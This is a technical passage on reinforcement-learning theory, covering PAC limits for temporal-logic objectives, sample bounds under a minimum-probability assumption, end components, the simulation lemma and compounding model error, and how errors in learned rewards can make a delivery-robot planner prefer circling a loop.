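*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves a more general limit using two environments, each of which can be pictured as a pair of doors. In one environment, door A leads to the goal and door B to a pit with no way out. In the other, the doors are swapped. Whichever door the robot tries opens with probability p and otherwise stays shut. The robot does not know which environment it is in, and its task is to reach the goal eventually. The argument has five steps.

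1. Until a door opens, both environments produce the same data.
2. A learner with only that data cannot do better than guess, so in at least one of the environments it finds a near-optimal policy at most half the time.
3. In N tries, no door opens with probability (1 − p)^N.
4. Nobody has told the learner how small p can be. For any N, some value of p makes (1 − p)^N as close to 1 as you like. At p = one in a billion, a million tries open nothing 99.9 per cent of the time.
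5. The task has no deadline, so a small p does not make a mistake cheaper. Always trying the right door succeeds with probability 1, and always trying the wrong one succeeds with probability 0.

The learner's risk of failure is therefore at least ½(1 − p)^N in one of the environments. To reduce this risk to δ, the learner needs N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p). A 5 per cent risk requires 2,302 tries at p = 0.001 and 2.3 million at p = 0.000001. No number of tries is enough for every p, so no finite sample can support a PAC guarantee here. The argument fails if somebody supplies a lower limit on p, which removes step 4, or sets a deadline, which removes step 5.

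The full theorem covers linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "eventually reach the goal" or "always keep the pole upright". Yang and colleagues prove that such a requirement has a PAC guarantee if and only if some fixed number of steps always settles whether it holds. With a PAC guarantee, the accuracy, the confidence and the size of the environment fix the sample size in advance. "Reach the goal within 100 steps" meets the condition, but "eventually reach the goal" and "always keep the pole upright" do not. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) extends the positive result beyond this logic. Discounted reward also qualifies, because rewards after a long enough time add almost nothing to the total.

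Yang and colleagues also ran existing learning algorithms on environments of this kind. In the two-door problem, they varied p from 0.1 down to 0.001, used up to 100,000 samples, and measured how often each algorithm found a policy within 0.1 of the best. For each p, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 as samples accumulated, but the number of samples needed for 90 per cent success rose steeply as p fell. A designer who does not know p therefore cannot tell from the number of samples how likely a learner is to have found such a policy.

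Checking a finished policy is no easier. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) studies a certificate that proves a policy reaches its goal with probability 1. The certificate gives each state a rank of zero or more, which must fall on average by at least some fixed amount at every step before the goal. For the robot at the door, the rank can be the expected number of tries left, which is 1,000 before a try. After the try, it is 0 with probability 0.001 and still 1,000 with probability 0.999, so the average is 999. Without the opening transition, the rank could never fall and no certificate would exist. Akshay and colleagues prove that, without further information about the probabilities, no algorithm can learn a correct certificate or verify a proposed one from a number of samples fixed in advance.

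With a map, the designers can settle the two-door question without any trials. If the map shows that door A leads to the goal, the robot should always try door A, and its chance of success is 1 for every positive p. The designers still need data for the door with the alarm, because the chance of success there depends on the ratio of two small probabilities. If they know the support, they know which outcomes they have yet to see and can keep testing until their bounds are tight enough, though the support alone doesn't determine how many tries that will take.

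### A lower limit on the probabilities

Without a map, designers can assume a lower bound p_min, as black-box methods do. An action tried n times then fails to show a given possible outcome with probability at most (1 − p_min)^n. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, set this equal to the permitted risk δ and solve for n:

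n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p_min)

With p_min = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the required number of tries is 2,995. If the door has stayed shut through that many, the designers can exclude the missing transition at 95 per cent confidence. To continue as in a grey box with a total permitted risk of 5 per cent, they might allot 1 per cent to the door's support, which takes 4,603 tries, and 4 per cent to confidence intervals on the probabilities.

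A whole environment has many transitions to check, and they must share the 5 per cent risk. Ashok and colleagues divide it by the number of state-action pairs seen so far and by 1/p_min, the largest possible number of outcomes per action. With 1,000 state-action pairs and p_min = 0.001, each transition gets a millionth of the 5 per cent. Each action then needs 16,803 tries, less than six times as many as for the single door.

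The guarantee depends on p_min being low enough. If the designers set p_min to 0.01 for a door that opens with probability 0.001, they will stop after 299 failed attempts. The door will stay shut through all 299 attempts 74 per cent of the time, so a test with a stated error risk of 5 per cent will usually conclude, wrongly, that the door cannot open.

Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the system. Ashok and colleagues mention chemical reactions, whose rates usually have known bounds, and models written in the language of the verification program PRISM, where the bound can be read from the model's description. Agarwal, Guha and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP*, call it a light assumption compared with knowing the entire graph. The same difficulty arises in their study of long-run average reward, because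 an existing theorem that uses errors in the probabilities to bound the error in the average applies only once the learner has the graph exactly right. For a door on a particular site, though, a trustworthy p_min would probably have to come from knowledge of how the door works.

### End components

A planner also needs the graph to find end components. An end component is a set of states, with some of their actions, in which none of those actions can lead out of the set and every state can reach every other. A policy can stay in one forever. For example, two tiles form an end component if the robot can drive back and forth between them. The robot's position in front of a door that never opens also forms one, with the action of trying the door. If the door can open, even with probability 0.001, trying it can lead out, so that position and action no longer form an end component.

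End components can keep a planner's upper bound on the value too high. Suppose two tiles, A and B, are connected to each other, and the only way out is the long route from A, which succeeds with probability 0.85. The planner starts with an upper bound of 1 for both tiles. For A, the Bellman backup takes the larger of 0.85 for leaving and 1 for driving to B, so the bound stays at 1. For B, it copies the 1 from A. The bounds never fall because each is computed from the other, even though driving back and forth delivers nothing. The planner can fix this by finding the end component and lowering the bound for all its states to the value of the best way out, here 0.85. If there is no way out and no goal inside, the bound becomes 0.

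Whether a set of states is an end component depends on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. If the support is known, a graph search finds every end component without any data. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) notes that this search cannot fail if the learned graph is correct, so the only danger is a state or transition that the learner has not yet seen. Overlooking a rare exit makes the planner lower the bound too far, possibly to 0 for a state from which success is certain. To avoid this, the black-box method of Ashok and colleagues waits until it has tried, as often as p_min requires, every action that seems to stay inside the set.

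Ashok and colleagues measured how much the extra knowledge helps on 16 benchmarks, which included both MDPs and games with two opposing players. In the black-box runs the program had p_min. In the grey-box runs it also had the number of possible outcomes of each action, so it could tell when it had seen them all. After 30 minutes they recorded the width of the interval around the probability of reaching the goal. A width of 1 means the program has learned nothing, because every probability lies between 0 and 1. These are some of the results:

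| Benchmark | States | Interval width, grey box | Interval width, black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| pacman | 498 | 0.00058 | 0.0086 |
| consensus | 272 | 0.00945 | 0.171 |
| wlan-0 | 2,954 | 0 | 0.8667 |
| philosophers-3 | 956 | 0 | 1 |
| firewire | 83,153 | 0.0057 | 1 |
| mdsm-1 | 62,245 | 0.09625 | 1 |

In the grey box, the width was below 0.01 on 15 of the 16 benchmarks. In the black box, it was below 0.1 on only 6, and on 5 it was still 1. Size alone does not explain the failures, since philosophers-3 has fewer than a thousand states.

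The comparison does not isolate the effect of end components, because knowing the outcomes also tightens the bounds in another way. In the black box, the program must assume that any unaccounted probability could lead to certain success or certain failure. In the grey box, it can use the best and worst values among the known next states instead. Even the black-box results were a large advance, since an earlier algorithm with the same kind of guarantee would have needed about 10^338 steps on the consensus benchmark before its first update. Kueffner and colleagues later found that most methods of this type reuse their whole error allowance each time they recompute the intervals, which invalidates their proofs. Kueffner and colleagues exempt the 2019 method, which divides the allowance between rounds.

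### Tasks with deadlines

One objection is that no real task lasts forever, since batteries run out and shifts end. This objection holds for short tasks. With a fixed deadline there is no jump, and Yang and colleagues' impossibility result no longer applies. Fruit and colleagues note that unreachable states also stop being a problem, because the learner explores only the states it can reach in time. If the robot has 20 tries, omitting the door from its model causes a loss of 0.02, similar to an ordinary estimation error.

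A deadline helps much less when it is long compared with 1/p. A robot that tries the door every ten seconds makes 5,000 tries in about 14 hours, and omitting the transition then causes an error of 0.99 in the probability of getting through. The data needed to rule out such an error also grows with the deadline. To be 95 per cent confident that a robot with H tries would get through less than 5 per cent of the time, designers need ln 0.05 / ln 0.95, or about 58, failed trials per try, with no successes. That is about 1,170 trials for 20 tries and 292,000 for 5,000 tries. With a trustworthy p_min of 0.001, 2,995 failed trials are enough for any deadline. If an exact map shows a solid wall behind the door, no trials are needed.

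## How errors in learned probabilities add up over a plan

Once a model has the right support, its remaining transition errors are wrong probabilities, and their effect depends on how many times the plan relies on them. On the delivery robot's 50-tile walkway, the designers estimate from trials that the robot crosses each tile with probability 0.99, but the true probability is 0.98. The model therefore forecasts a 0.99^50, or 0.605, chance of crossing the whole walkway, while the true chance is 0.98^50, or 0.364, so an error of 0.01 per tile produces an error of 0.241 in the forecast.

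### Running the model beside the world

We can bound this growth by running the model and the world side by side under the same policy. If their transition probabilities in every state are within a total variation distance ε of each other, the two distributions share at least 1 − ε of their probability. On a tile, they share 0.98 for getting across and 0.01 for falling, which makes 0.99. We can therefore link the random draws, in what is called a coupling, so that the model and the world move from the same state to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε. After H steps, they have followed the same path with probability at least (1 − ε)^H. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove the same result by tracking the probability that the two distributions share, which they call the overlap.

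If the plan earns a single payoff between 0 and 1 at the end, runs that never separate earn the same in both, and those that separate differ by at most 1. The forecast error is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε)^H, which is 0.395 for the walkway. A simpler bound is min(1, Hε), or 0.5 for the walkway, because each step adds at most ε to the chance of having separated. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove the simpler bound for software that predicts, stage by stage, how a machine-learning program would run.

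The actual error of 0.241 is smaller than either bound because a robot that has fallen cannot fall again. With linked draws, the model and the world separate in only 31.8 per cent of crossings, since many crossings end early with a fall in both. In 7.7 per cent of crossings they separate, but the robot in the model falls on a later tile and loses its parcel too. That leaves 24.1 per cent in which the parcel is delivered in the model but not in the world. The bound of 0.395 is still the best possible without more information, because if every tile were perfectly safe and the model used 0.99, the error would be exactly 1 − 0.605 = 0.395.

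Errors in opposite directions can cancel. If half the tiles had a true survival probability of 0.98 and the other half were perfectly safe, a model that used 0.99 for every tile would be wrong by 0.01 on each, but its forecast of 0.605 would be close to the true 0.603. The walkway's designers can't count on this, because they use one estimate for all 50 tiles, and if it is too high for one tile, it is too high for all of them.

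### Steps fixed by the rules

In the coupling argument, each step multiplies the chance of staying together by 1 − ε. A deterministic step that the model has exactly right multiplies this chance by 1 and so adds no error. Suppose railings make a fall impossible on 45 of the 50 tiles and the map shows them. At most 5 steps on any path then rely on a learned probability, and the error bound drops from 0.395 to 1 − 0.99^5, or about 0.05. The forecast is 0.951 and the true chance is 0.904, an error of 0.047.

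The accumulated error depends on how often a path uses learned probabilities, not on how many the model contains. The original walkway model has only one learned probability but uses it 50 times. If the robot can drive in a loop over one uncertain tile, the error in that tile's probability counts each time the robot crosses it.

An example in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) shows the same effect with discounted rewards. In each period, a firm decides whether to keep or replace an engine with low or high mileage, so the model has four sets of transition probabilities. Only keeping a low-mileage engine has an uncertain result. The program estimates all four sets from samples, but a deterministic outcome is the same in every sample, so all the sampling error comes from the uncertain transition. Over 200 repetitions, the average error in the value fell from 0.5015 with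 25 samples of each action to 0.0362 with 5,000. The error fell by a factor of about 14 with 200 times as much data, which is close to the usual square-root rate. A designer who knew the three deterministic transitions beforehand could have used all the samples to estimate the uncertain one.

### The simulation lemma

Many tasks give a reward at every step instead of once at the end. The standard bound for these tasks is the simulation lemma, which compares a fixed policy's value in the world with its value in the model. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced the lemma to analyse a learner that explores an unknown environment.

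In the modern version, rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and the model's rewards are exact (errors in estimated rewards add a separate term). P and V are the true transition probabilities and values, and P̂ and V̂ are the model's. The largest possible value, V_max = R_max / (1 − γ), comes from collecting R_max at every step forever. D is the largest difference between V and V̂ in any state. The derivation follows a version that Lobel and Parr reproduce, but uses total variation distance.

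1. In each state, the value is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state: V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′)V(s′) in the world and V̂(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′)V̂(s′) in the model.
2. Subtracting one from the other cancels the rewards: V(s) − V̂(s) = γ [Σ P(s′)V(s′) − Σ P̂(s′)V̂(s′)].
3. Adding and subtracting Σ P̂(s′)V(s′) splits the difference in two: V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s′) − P̂(s′)]V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′)[V(s′) − V̂(s′)].
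4. The first sum is the effect of wrong probabilities on this step. The model has put at most ε of the probability on the wrong states, and the values of any two states differ by at most V_max, so this sum is at most εV_max in size.
5. The second sum is an average of the value errors in the next states. None of them exceeds D, so the average doesn't either.
6. The error in every state is therefore at most γεV_max + γD. This includes the state with the largest error, so D ≤ γεV_max + γD.
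7. Solving for D gives D ≤ γεV_max / (1 − γ), which is the same as γεR_max / (1 − γ)².

Kearns and Singh's original lemma requires much greater accuracy and measures it separately for each transition probability. Every estimate must be within a margin of the true value that shrinks with the square of the product of the number of states and the number of steps. For 50 states, 50 steps, a largest total reward of 1 and a permitted value error of 0.1, the margin is around (0.1 / 2,500)², or 1.6 billionths, ignoring constant factors. The bound min(1, Hε) permits a total variation error of 0.002 per step in the same case. Their proof sets aside paths that use very unlikely transitions, because even a small absolute error in those probabilities can be a large relative one. It then multiplies the relative errors along the remaining paths.

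*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) extends the lemma from policies that depend only on the current state to policies that use the whole history, such as one that slows a robot down after its first slip.

### The tight version

Step 6 is wasteful over long horizons. It allows the model to misplace a further ε of the probability at every step, as if all of it were still in the right place. With ε = 0.01, this amounts to more than the entire probability after 100 steps. Lobel and Parr avoid the double counting by using the overlap, which falls as (1 − ε)^t and never goes below zero. With exact rewards, their bound is

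γεR_max / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)]

Lobel and Parr's bound differs from the standard bound only in the extra γε, which makes the denominator larger. The two bounds are almost equal when ε is tiny, and Lobel and Parr show that the standard bound is the best linear approximation to theirs. The gap between them grows at longer horizons, as in these values for ε = 0.01 and R_max = 1.

| Discount factor γ | Largest possible value | Standard bound | Tight bound |
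|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

In the last row, the standard error bound is ten times the largest possible value, so it gives no information. The tight bound is informative but weak, since the forecast could still be wrong by 91 per cent of the maximum.

No tighter bound is possible from ε alone. Lobel and Parr prove this with two states, one that gives a reward of 1 at every step and one that gives none. In the world, each state leads only to itself, but in the model the rewarding state leads to the other with probability ε. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the rewarding state has a value of 100 in the world and 50.3 in the model, a difference exactly equal to the bound. If we treat the discount as a 1% chance of stopping at each step, the rewards are about twice as likely to end at any step in the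 model as in the world.

The model in this example contains a transition that the world lacks, so a planner that knew the exact support would not make this particular mistake. But knowing the support improves the worst case only slightly. If the world's rewarding state also led to the other state with a probability of one in a million, the model and the world would have the same support, and the error would still be 49.7. Knowing that a step is deterministic helps the planner far more.

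### Linear or quadratic growth

Luo and colleagues write that the value error grows quadratically with the horizon, while Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, calls the growth linear and says that nothing better is possible in general. Apart from constant factors, both describe the bound in step 7. Jiang leaves V_max in the formula, so only one factor of 1/(1 − γ) is visible. Luo and colleagues write V_max out as R_max / (1 − γ), which adds another. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states the bound with V_max and defines V_max directly underneath, which makes both forms visible.

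Which description is more useful depends on whether the maximum reward per step or the maximum total reward stays fixed as the horizon grows. If each step can give a reward of up to 1, a longer horizon gives errors more time to build up and also raises the total reward available. With ε = 0.001, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the bound from 0.09 to 9.9, a factor of 110. But the largest possible value also rises, from 10 to 100, so the bound grows from 0.9 to 9.9 per cent of the maximum, a factor of 11. The reward for delivering a parcel is 1 however far the robot carries it, so for deliveries the error bound grows linearly with the horizon.

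The amount of data needed depends on the same choice. According to *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms*, the number of samples sufficient for a fixed absolute error grows as 1/(1 − γ)³, but for a fixed error relative to the largest possible value it grows as 1/(1 − γ). Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore multiplies that number by a thousand for absolute error and by ten for relative error.

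### The dispute over compounding error

People who build learned simulators often describe the growth of errors in much stronger terms. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes small inaccuracies as accumulating multiplicatively. The concern is that a model run forward for many steps takes its own predictions as input, so it starts each step from a state that is already slightly wrong. Researchers call this compounding error. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists several remedies that help but concludes that none eliminates the problem. Luo and colleagues give it as the reason some methods run their models for fewer than ten steps at a time.

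The growth can even be exponential if we measure the error as a distance between states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound that grows roughly as L^H, where L is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. Suppose a robot's model adds 1 millimetre of position error at each step. After 50 steps, the total error is more than a metre if each step also increases the existing error by 10 per cent, but it never reaches a centimetre if each step reduces the existing error by 10 per cent.

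The simulation lemma doesn't contradict this, because it measures error as a difference between probabilities. A model that predicts a single position, always 1 millimetre off, puts all its probability on a state that never occurs. Its total variation distance from the true distribution is 1, the maximum, so the lemma gives no guarantee for even one step.

Jiang suggests that the practical trouble with learned models may come from how they are trained. In theory, he points out, they accumulate error no faster than "model-free" methods, which learn values or policies directly from experience, and sometimes more slowly. The theory assumes that the model outputs probabilities and is trained by maximum likelihood, which picks the model that makes the recorded transitions most probable. With enough data, and if the true model is among the candidates, this makes the total variation error small.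 Most deep-learning work instead trains a model to output one next state and penalises its squared distance from the recorded one, which doesn't make the total variation error small. Some of the evidence needed to settle the dispute has not yet been collected.

Training a model to minimise squared error can lead it to predict impossible states. Suppose a robot passes a post 1 metre to the left or 1 metre to the right, equally often. A model that always predicts the left side has an average squared error of ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. A model that predicts the middle, where the post is, has an error of only 1. Training therefore favours a position the robot can never occupy, and the next prediction starts from there. Jiang cites experiments by Talvitie in 2017, in which models of raw screen images easily produced configurations that were impossible in the real system, and errors often accumulated badly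 afterwards. If the planner knows the rules, it can reject such states.

MuZero's training avoids predicting positions, but Jiang shows that a simplified version of its loss can also be lower for a wrong model than for the true one. In his example, the environment moves to state A or state C with equal probability. In A, going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0. In C, the rewards are reversed. The simplified loss checks only the predicted rewards along a recorded series of actions. The true model draws A or C at random, and its draw differs from the recorded state half the time, so its average squared error is ½. A false model with a single state B, where both actions give ½, has an error of only ¼. The true model has the larger loss even with unlimited data. A policy that chooses the better action in each state always gets a reward of 1, but its value under the false model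 is ½.

Squared error is a reasonable choice when nearby states have similar values. If moving the robot by 1 millimetre changes its value by at most 0.001, a prediction that is 5 millimetres off causes a value error of at most 0.005 on that step. Jiang mentions that this works in theory and in practice for linear control problems, such as keeping a machine near a set point. Squared error fails near the edge of the walkway, where a few millimetres can determine whether the robot falls.

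Guarantees based on smoothness can also be very restrictive. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) bounds the value error of deterministic models when γ·L·(1 + L_π) is below 1, where L_π is the most the policy's action can change per unit change in the state. If L = 1 and γ = 0.99, L_π has to be below about 0.01, so the policy's action can hardly depend on where the robot is. A model that breaks this condition may still work, but the proof no longer covers it.

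Maximum likelihood also has a weakness, because its guarantee assumes that the true model is one of the candidates. Lee and colleagues construct a case where it isn't. Two options succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.3, and each also produces ten yes-or-no details that have no bearing on success. Each detail is "yes" with probability 0.1 for the better option and 0.9 for the worse one. For each option, the model has to use a single probability for success and all ten details, so the maximum-likelihood fit is about 0.16 for the better option and 0.85 for the worse. A planner with this model always picks the worse option, which lowers its chance of success from 0.8 to 0.3. The failure comes from a model too simple for the data and a loss that counts irrelevant details, and it doesn't depend on planning ahead.

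Recent experiments give each side some support. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) compares models that share the same underlying network, data and training and describe future states in text. Models that fed their predictions back in were less accurate over long horizons than models that did not, and better training did not eliminate the difference. When the researchers planted a false fact in the state, the models that reused their predictions kept repeating it. These models write text, so a squared error on positions is unlikely to be the cause. The result is consistent with the linear bound, which allows errors to build up at every reused prediction.

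By contrast, *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) reports that robot policies performed better when trained on longer imagined runs, within the range tested. It suggests that longer runs help because they more often reach a success the policy can learn from. The improvement depended on a model trained to stay accurate over long runs. A comparison model's predictions were badly corrupted by step 100 in all three robot trajectories shown.

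Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds*, take the theory further than Jiang. They analyse models fitted by maximum likelihood and planners that assume either the best or the worst model consistent with the data. The number of recorded runs needed hardly depends on the horizon if the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the transition probabilities are the same at every step, and the true model is among the candidates. If the record of past runs is also fixed and there are finitely many candidate models, the number does not depend on the horizon at all.

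This is consistent with a bound of Hε because longer runs also contain more data, so ε shrinks as H grows. Suppose the robot tries to cross the 50-tile walkway 100 times, with a true chance of success of 0.364 each time. It attempts about 3,200 tiles in total, and the estimated survival per tile is typically off by about 0.0025. If the same walkway is divided into 5,000 smaller tiles, with the same overall chance of success, the robot attempts about 315,000 tiles and the typical error per tile falls to about 0.000025. In both cases, Hε is about 0.12 or 0.13 and the typical error in the forecast is 0.046.

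The bounds of Wang and colleagues also shrink when the total reward varies little from run to run. In a deterministic environment, the loss from planning with a fixed record of K runs falls in proportion to 1/K instead of 1/√K, even if the learner does not know the environment is deterministic.

Jiang's reply is right that planning many steps ahead does not in itself make errors explode. But the guarantee requires a small total variation error, which is hard to measure or minimise for models that predict images. Since the lemma is already tight, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that improvements have to come from the training objective, which Jiang also identifies as the source of the problem. A small total variation error is much easier to achieve when the model has a known support and a few outcomes per action, because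 counting outcomes is maximum likelihood estimation and makes the error small once there are enough trials.

### When a new policy leaves the training data

The simulation lemma assumes an error of at most ε in every state and for every action the policy takes. Training measures something weaker, the average error over the recorded data. Those data come from an earlier policy, and the better policy the planner is looking for may visit different states.

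Suppose the robot kept to the middle of the walkway in 99 per cent of the recorded moves and drove along the edge in the other 1 per cent. The model's total variation error is 0.005 in the middle and 0.5 at the edge, so its average error over the data is about 0.01. The route along the edge is shorter, so a planner using this model chooses a policy that keeps the robot there for half its moves. The model's average error along the new path is about 0.25, because the robot is now at the edge 50 times as often as it was in the data.

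Jiang's form of the lemma needs the error to be small only on average over the states and actions that the policy meets in the real environment. A small training error stays small under a new policy if no state and action is much more common under that policy than in the data. If the new policy goes somewhere the data never went, the training error doesn't measure the model's accuracy there. Jiang also notes that the lemma holds when the average is taken over the states that the policy visits in the model instead. Planners can compute those states before the robot moves and check how much data they have for each.

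Luo and colleagues quote a second simulation lemma that uses the average error over the data and adds a penalty for any difference between the old and new policies. Even a small difference produces a large penalty. Suppose γ = 0.9, the largest reward is 1, and the old policy turned left half the time at each junction. If the new policy turns left 50.7 per cent of the time, the penalty is about 2.8, while the largest possible value is 10. The penalty applies in full even if the model fits the data perfectly, and it is infinite if the new policy takes an action that the old one never took.

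Broad data coverage is not enough if the loss ignores part of the data. In another of Jiang's examples, a learner makes a series of H left or right turns and earns 1 if the last turn is left. A false model predicts the same rewards, except that it predicts 100 for turning right every time. Random data cover every state and action well, but the simplified MuZero loss compares only rewards, so it can detect the error only if the data include a run with only right turns. With 50 turns, the chance of that in any one run is about one in a quadrillion. A planner using the false model would turn right every time and earn 0 instead of the predicted 100. Maximum likelihood would detect the error quickly, because the false model also predicts the wrong next state after a right turn.

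Exact rules stay reliable when the robot leaves the part of the walkway it has tried, because the map shows where the walkway ends whether or not the robot has driven there. Only the learned chance of falling becomes unreliable.

### From a wrong forecast to a wrong choice

So far the policy has been fixed, and the error was in its forecast. When a planner uses the forecasts to choose between policies, its loss can be twice as large. Let e be the largest error in any forecast. The best policy may look worse than it is by e, and the policy that the planner chooses may look better than it is by e. Lobel and Parr write the loss as a sum of three differences:

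- The best policy's true value minus its forecast is at most e.
- The best policy's forecast minus the chosen policy's forecast is at most 0, since the planner chose the policy with the highest forecast.
- The chosen policy's forecast minus its true value is at most e.

If no forecast is off by more than e, a planner that picks the option with the highest forecast loses at most 2e in its chance of success. Suppose a robot can take a walkway or a lift, and the model forecasts a 0.605 chance of success for the walkway and 0.60 for the lift. The true chances are 0.364 and 0.80. The larger error is 0.241, so the limit on the loss is 0.482. The planner chooses the walkway and loses 0.436. Picking the highest forecast also makes the planner more likely to pick one that is too high.

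A large error does not always change the planner's choice. If the long route is also available, with an accurate forecast of 0.85, the planner takes it and loses nothing from its mistake about the walkway. In the engine example, the program chose the correct policy in all 200 repetitions at every sample size, even when its average value error was 0.5. Lee and colleagues prove that the planner loses nothing when the true values of the two best options differ by more than 2e, and the same argument applies when the forecasts differ by that much.

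The robot's original choice between the short and long routes did not have that protection. The two forecasts differed by only 0.05, so the choice was certain to be right only if both were accurate to within 0.025. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that accuracy with 95 per cent confidence after 2,952 trials of a route, but the designers had only 10 trials of the short one.

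## Errors in the reward estimate

The bounds on transition error assumed exact rewards, which many tasks have. The rules of chess determine who has won, and a sensor at the customer's door can detect whether the parcel has arrived. Luo and colleagues note that designers often define the reward function themselves, which leaves only the transitions to learn. A passenger's comfort, the quality of an essay and a customer's approval have no such definition. People have to rate them, and the planner has to estimate ratings for every situation nobody has rated.

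A learned value function, like the one in AlphaZero, also gives each state an estimate. But it estimates future rewards that the rules determine, so a deeper search can replace the estimate with actual rewards. A planner that searches 50 steps ahead with γ = 0.99 uses the value estimate once, at the end, with a weight of 0.99^50, or about 0.605. If that estimate is off by 0.05, the error at the root is about 0.03. If instead every reward along the way is 0.05 too high, the error at the root is 0.05 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99^49), or about 1.97, and it grows with search depth.

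### How fast reward errors add up

If the transition probabilities are exact and every estimated reward is within ε_R of the true reward, then the error in a fixed policy's value has a simple bound.

1. With exact transitions, the policy produces the same paths, with the same probabilities, in the model and in the world.
2. At step t of any path, the two rewards differ by at most ε_R, and discounting multiplies the difference by γ^t.
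3. Over the whole path, the totals differ by at most ε_R(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε_R / (1 − γ).
4. Since this holds for every path, it also holds for the average over paths, which is the value.

With a deadline of H steps and no discount, the limit is H·ε_R. If the transitions are wrong too, the two errors add. In the form that Luo and colleagues give, converted to total variation distance, the simulation lemma becomes

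value error ≤ γεR_max / (1 − γ)² + ε_R / (1 − γ)

The transition term has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) because a wrong transition affects everything that comes after it. If the model puts the robot on the wrong tile at step 3, it counts all later rewards from the wrong place, whereas a wrong reward at step 3 affects only that step's reward and doesn't change the robot's position. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore multiplies the transition term by 110 but the reward term by only 10.

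Luo and colleagues conclude that reward error is "not severe" compared with transition error, and they leave it out of their second lemma. They are right that reward error grows more slowly with the horizon, but ε_R can be much larger than ε. At γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the reward term is larger whenever ε_R is more than 99 times ε. A well-tested robot might have an ε of 0.0001, while ratings of its driving could easily be off by 0.05. The transition term is then 0.99 and the reward term is 5. If the rules make every transition certain, all of the error comes from the reward estimate.

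### A loop that looks better than a delivery

Customers have complained about dented parcels, so the delivery robot's designers add a small reward for smooth driving, which they learn from ratings of recorded trips. Four tiles in the loading yard form a loop that the robot can drive around forever. Circling there has no real value, but the learned reward gives it 0.05 per step. With γ = 0.99, circling forever has an estimated value of 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5, while a delivery is worth 1, so the planner chooses to keep the robot circling.

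In the Bellman backup with γ = 0.99, postponing a delivery by one step lowers its value by 0.01, from 1 to 0.99, but the model's estimated reward for that step is 0.05. Postponing therefore always has the higher estimated value, and the robot never delivers. Any overestimate above 0.01 has the same effect. At γ = 0.95 postponing lowers the value by 0.05 and the two options tie, and at γ = 0.9 delivering immediately has the higher value. With a fixed deadline and no discount, the robot would circle until the last moment and then deliver, so the error would only make the parcel late.

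The exact map shows that every move in the loop is legal and that the fourth leads back to the first tile. It contains no information about what anyone wants from the robot, so it can't be used to tell that the loop is worthless. More transition data would not help, because the model already predicts correctly that the robot returns to where it started. The map can still be used to find the end components, which are the places where a reward error can build up without end. A graph search lists them all, so the designers can check the learned reward in each one.

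Even an error that is the same everywhere can change the plan. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every score does not change which of several finished answers scores highest. This holds for a single choice, but a constant added to the reward at every step favours policies that take more steps, and it cancels only when all policies run for the same number of steps. If the learned reward were 0.05 too high on every tile of the site, the robot would still gain by never finishing.

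### Which data repair a reward

More ratings remove some reward errors and leave others. *On Training in Imagination* analyses this for REINFORCE, a learning method that runs a policy and then makes the actions that preceded a high total reward more likely. If the errors in the ratings are independent and average zero, REINFORCE still changes the policy in the right direction on average, and the extra scatter shrinks in proportion to 1/K when it averages K runs. If the ratings have a systematic bias, the expected squared error in the direction is

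(variance of one run) / K + ‖∇B‖²

Here B is the total bias that the policy collects, and ∇B describes how B changes with the policy. More runs reduce only the first term. A policy that circles more often collects more bias, so ∇B is not zero for the robot. REINFORCE will therefore keep drifting towards the loop until somebody rates the loop correctly.

The paper's main subject is a policy that trains entirely on imagined runs, with one learned model for the transitions and another for the rewards. It separates their effects for deterministic environments:

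value error ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + ε_dyn · γL_r(1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))]

The reward term is the one derived above. In the other term, ε_dyn is the largest distance between a predicted next state and the true one. L_f, L_r and L_π limit how sharply the next state, the reward and the policy's action can change with their inputs. With γ = 0.9, L_r = 1 and L_f = L_π = 0.5, an error of 0.01 in each model contributes up to 0.10 through the rewards and 0.42 through the transitions. The assumption about L_r is strong. For example, a delivery reward jumps from 0 to 1 at the customer's door, so a position error of a millimetre there can change the reward by 1.

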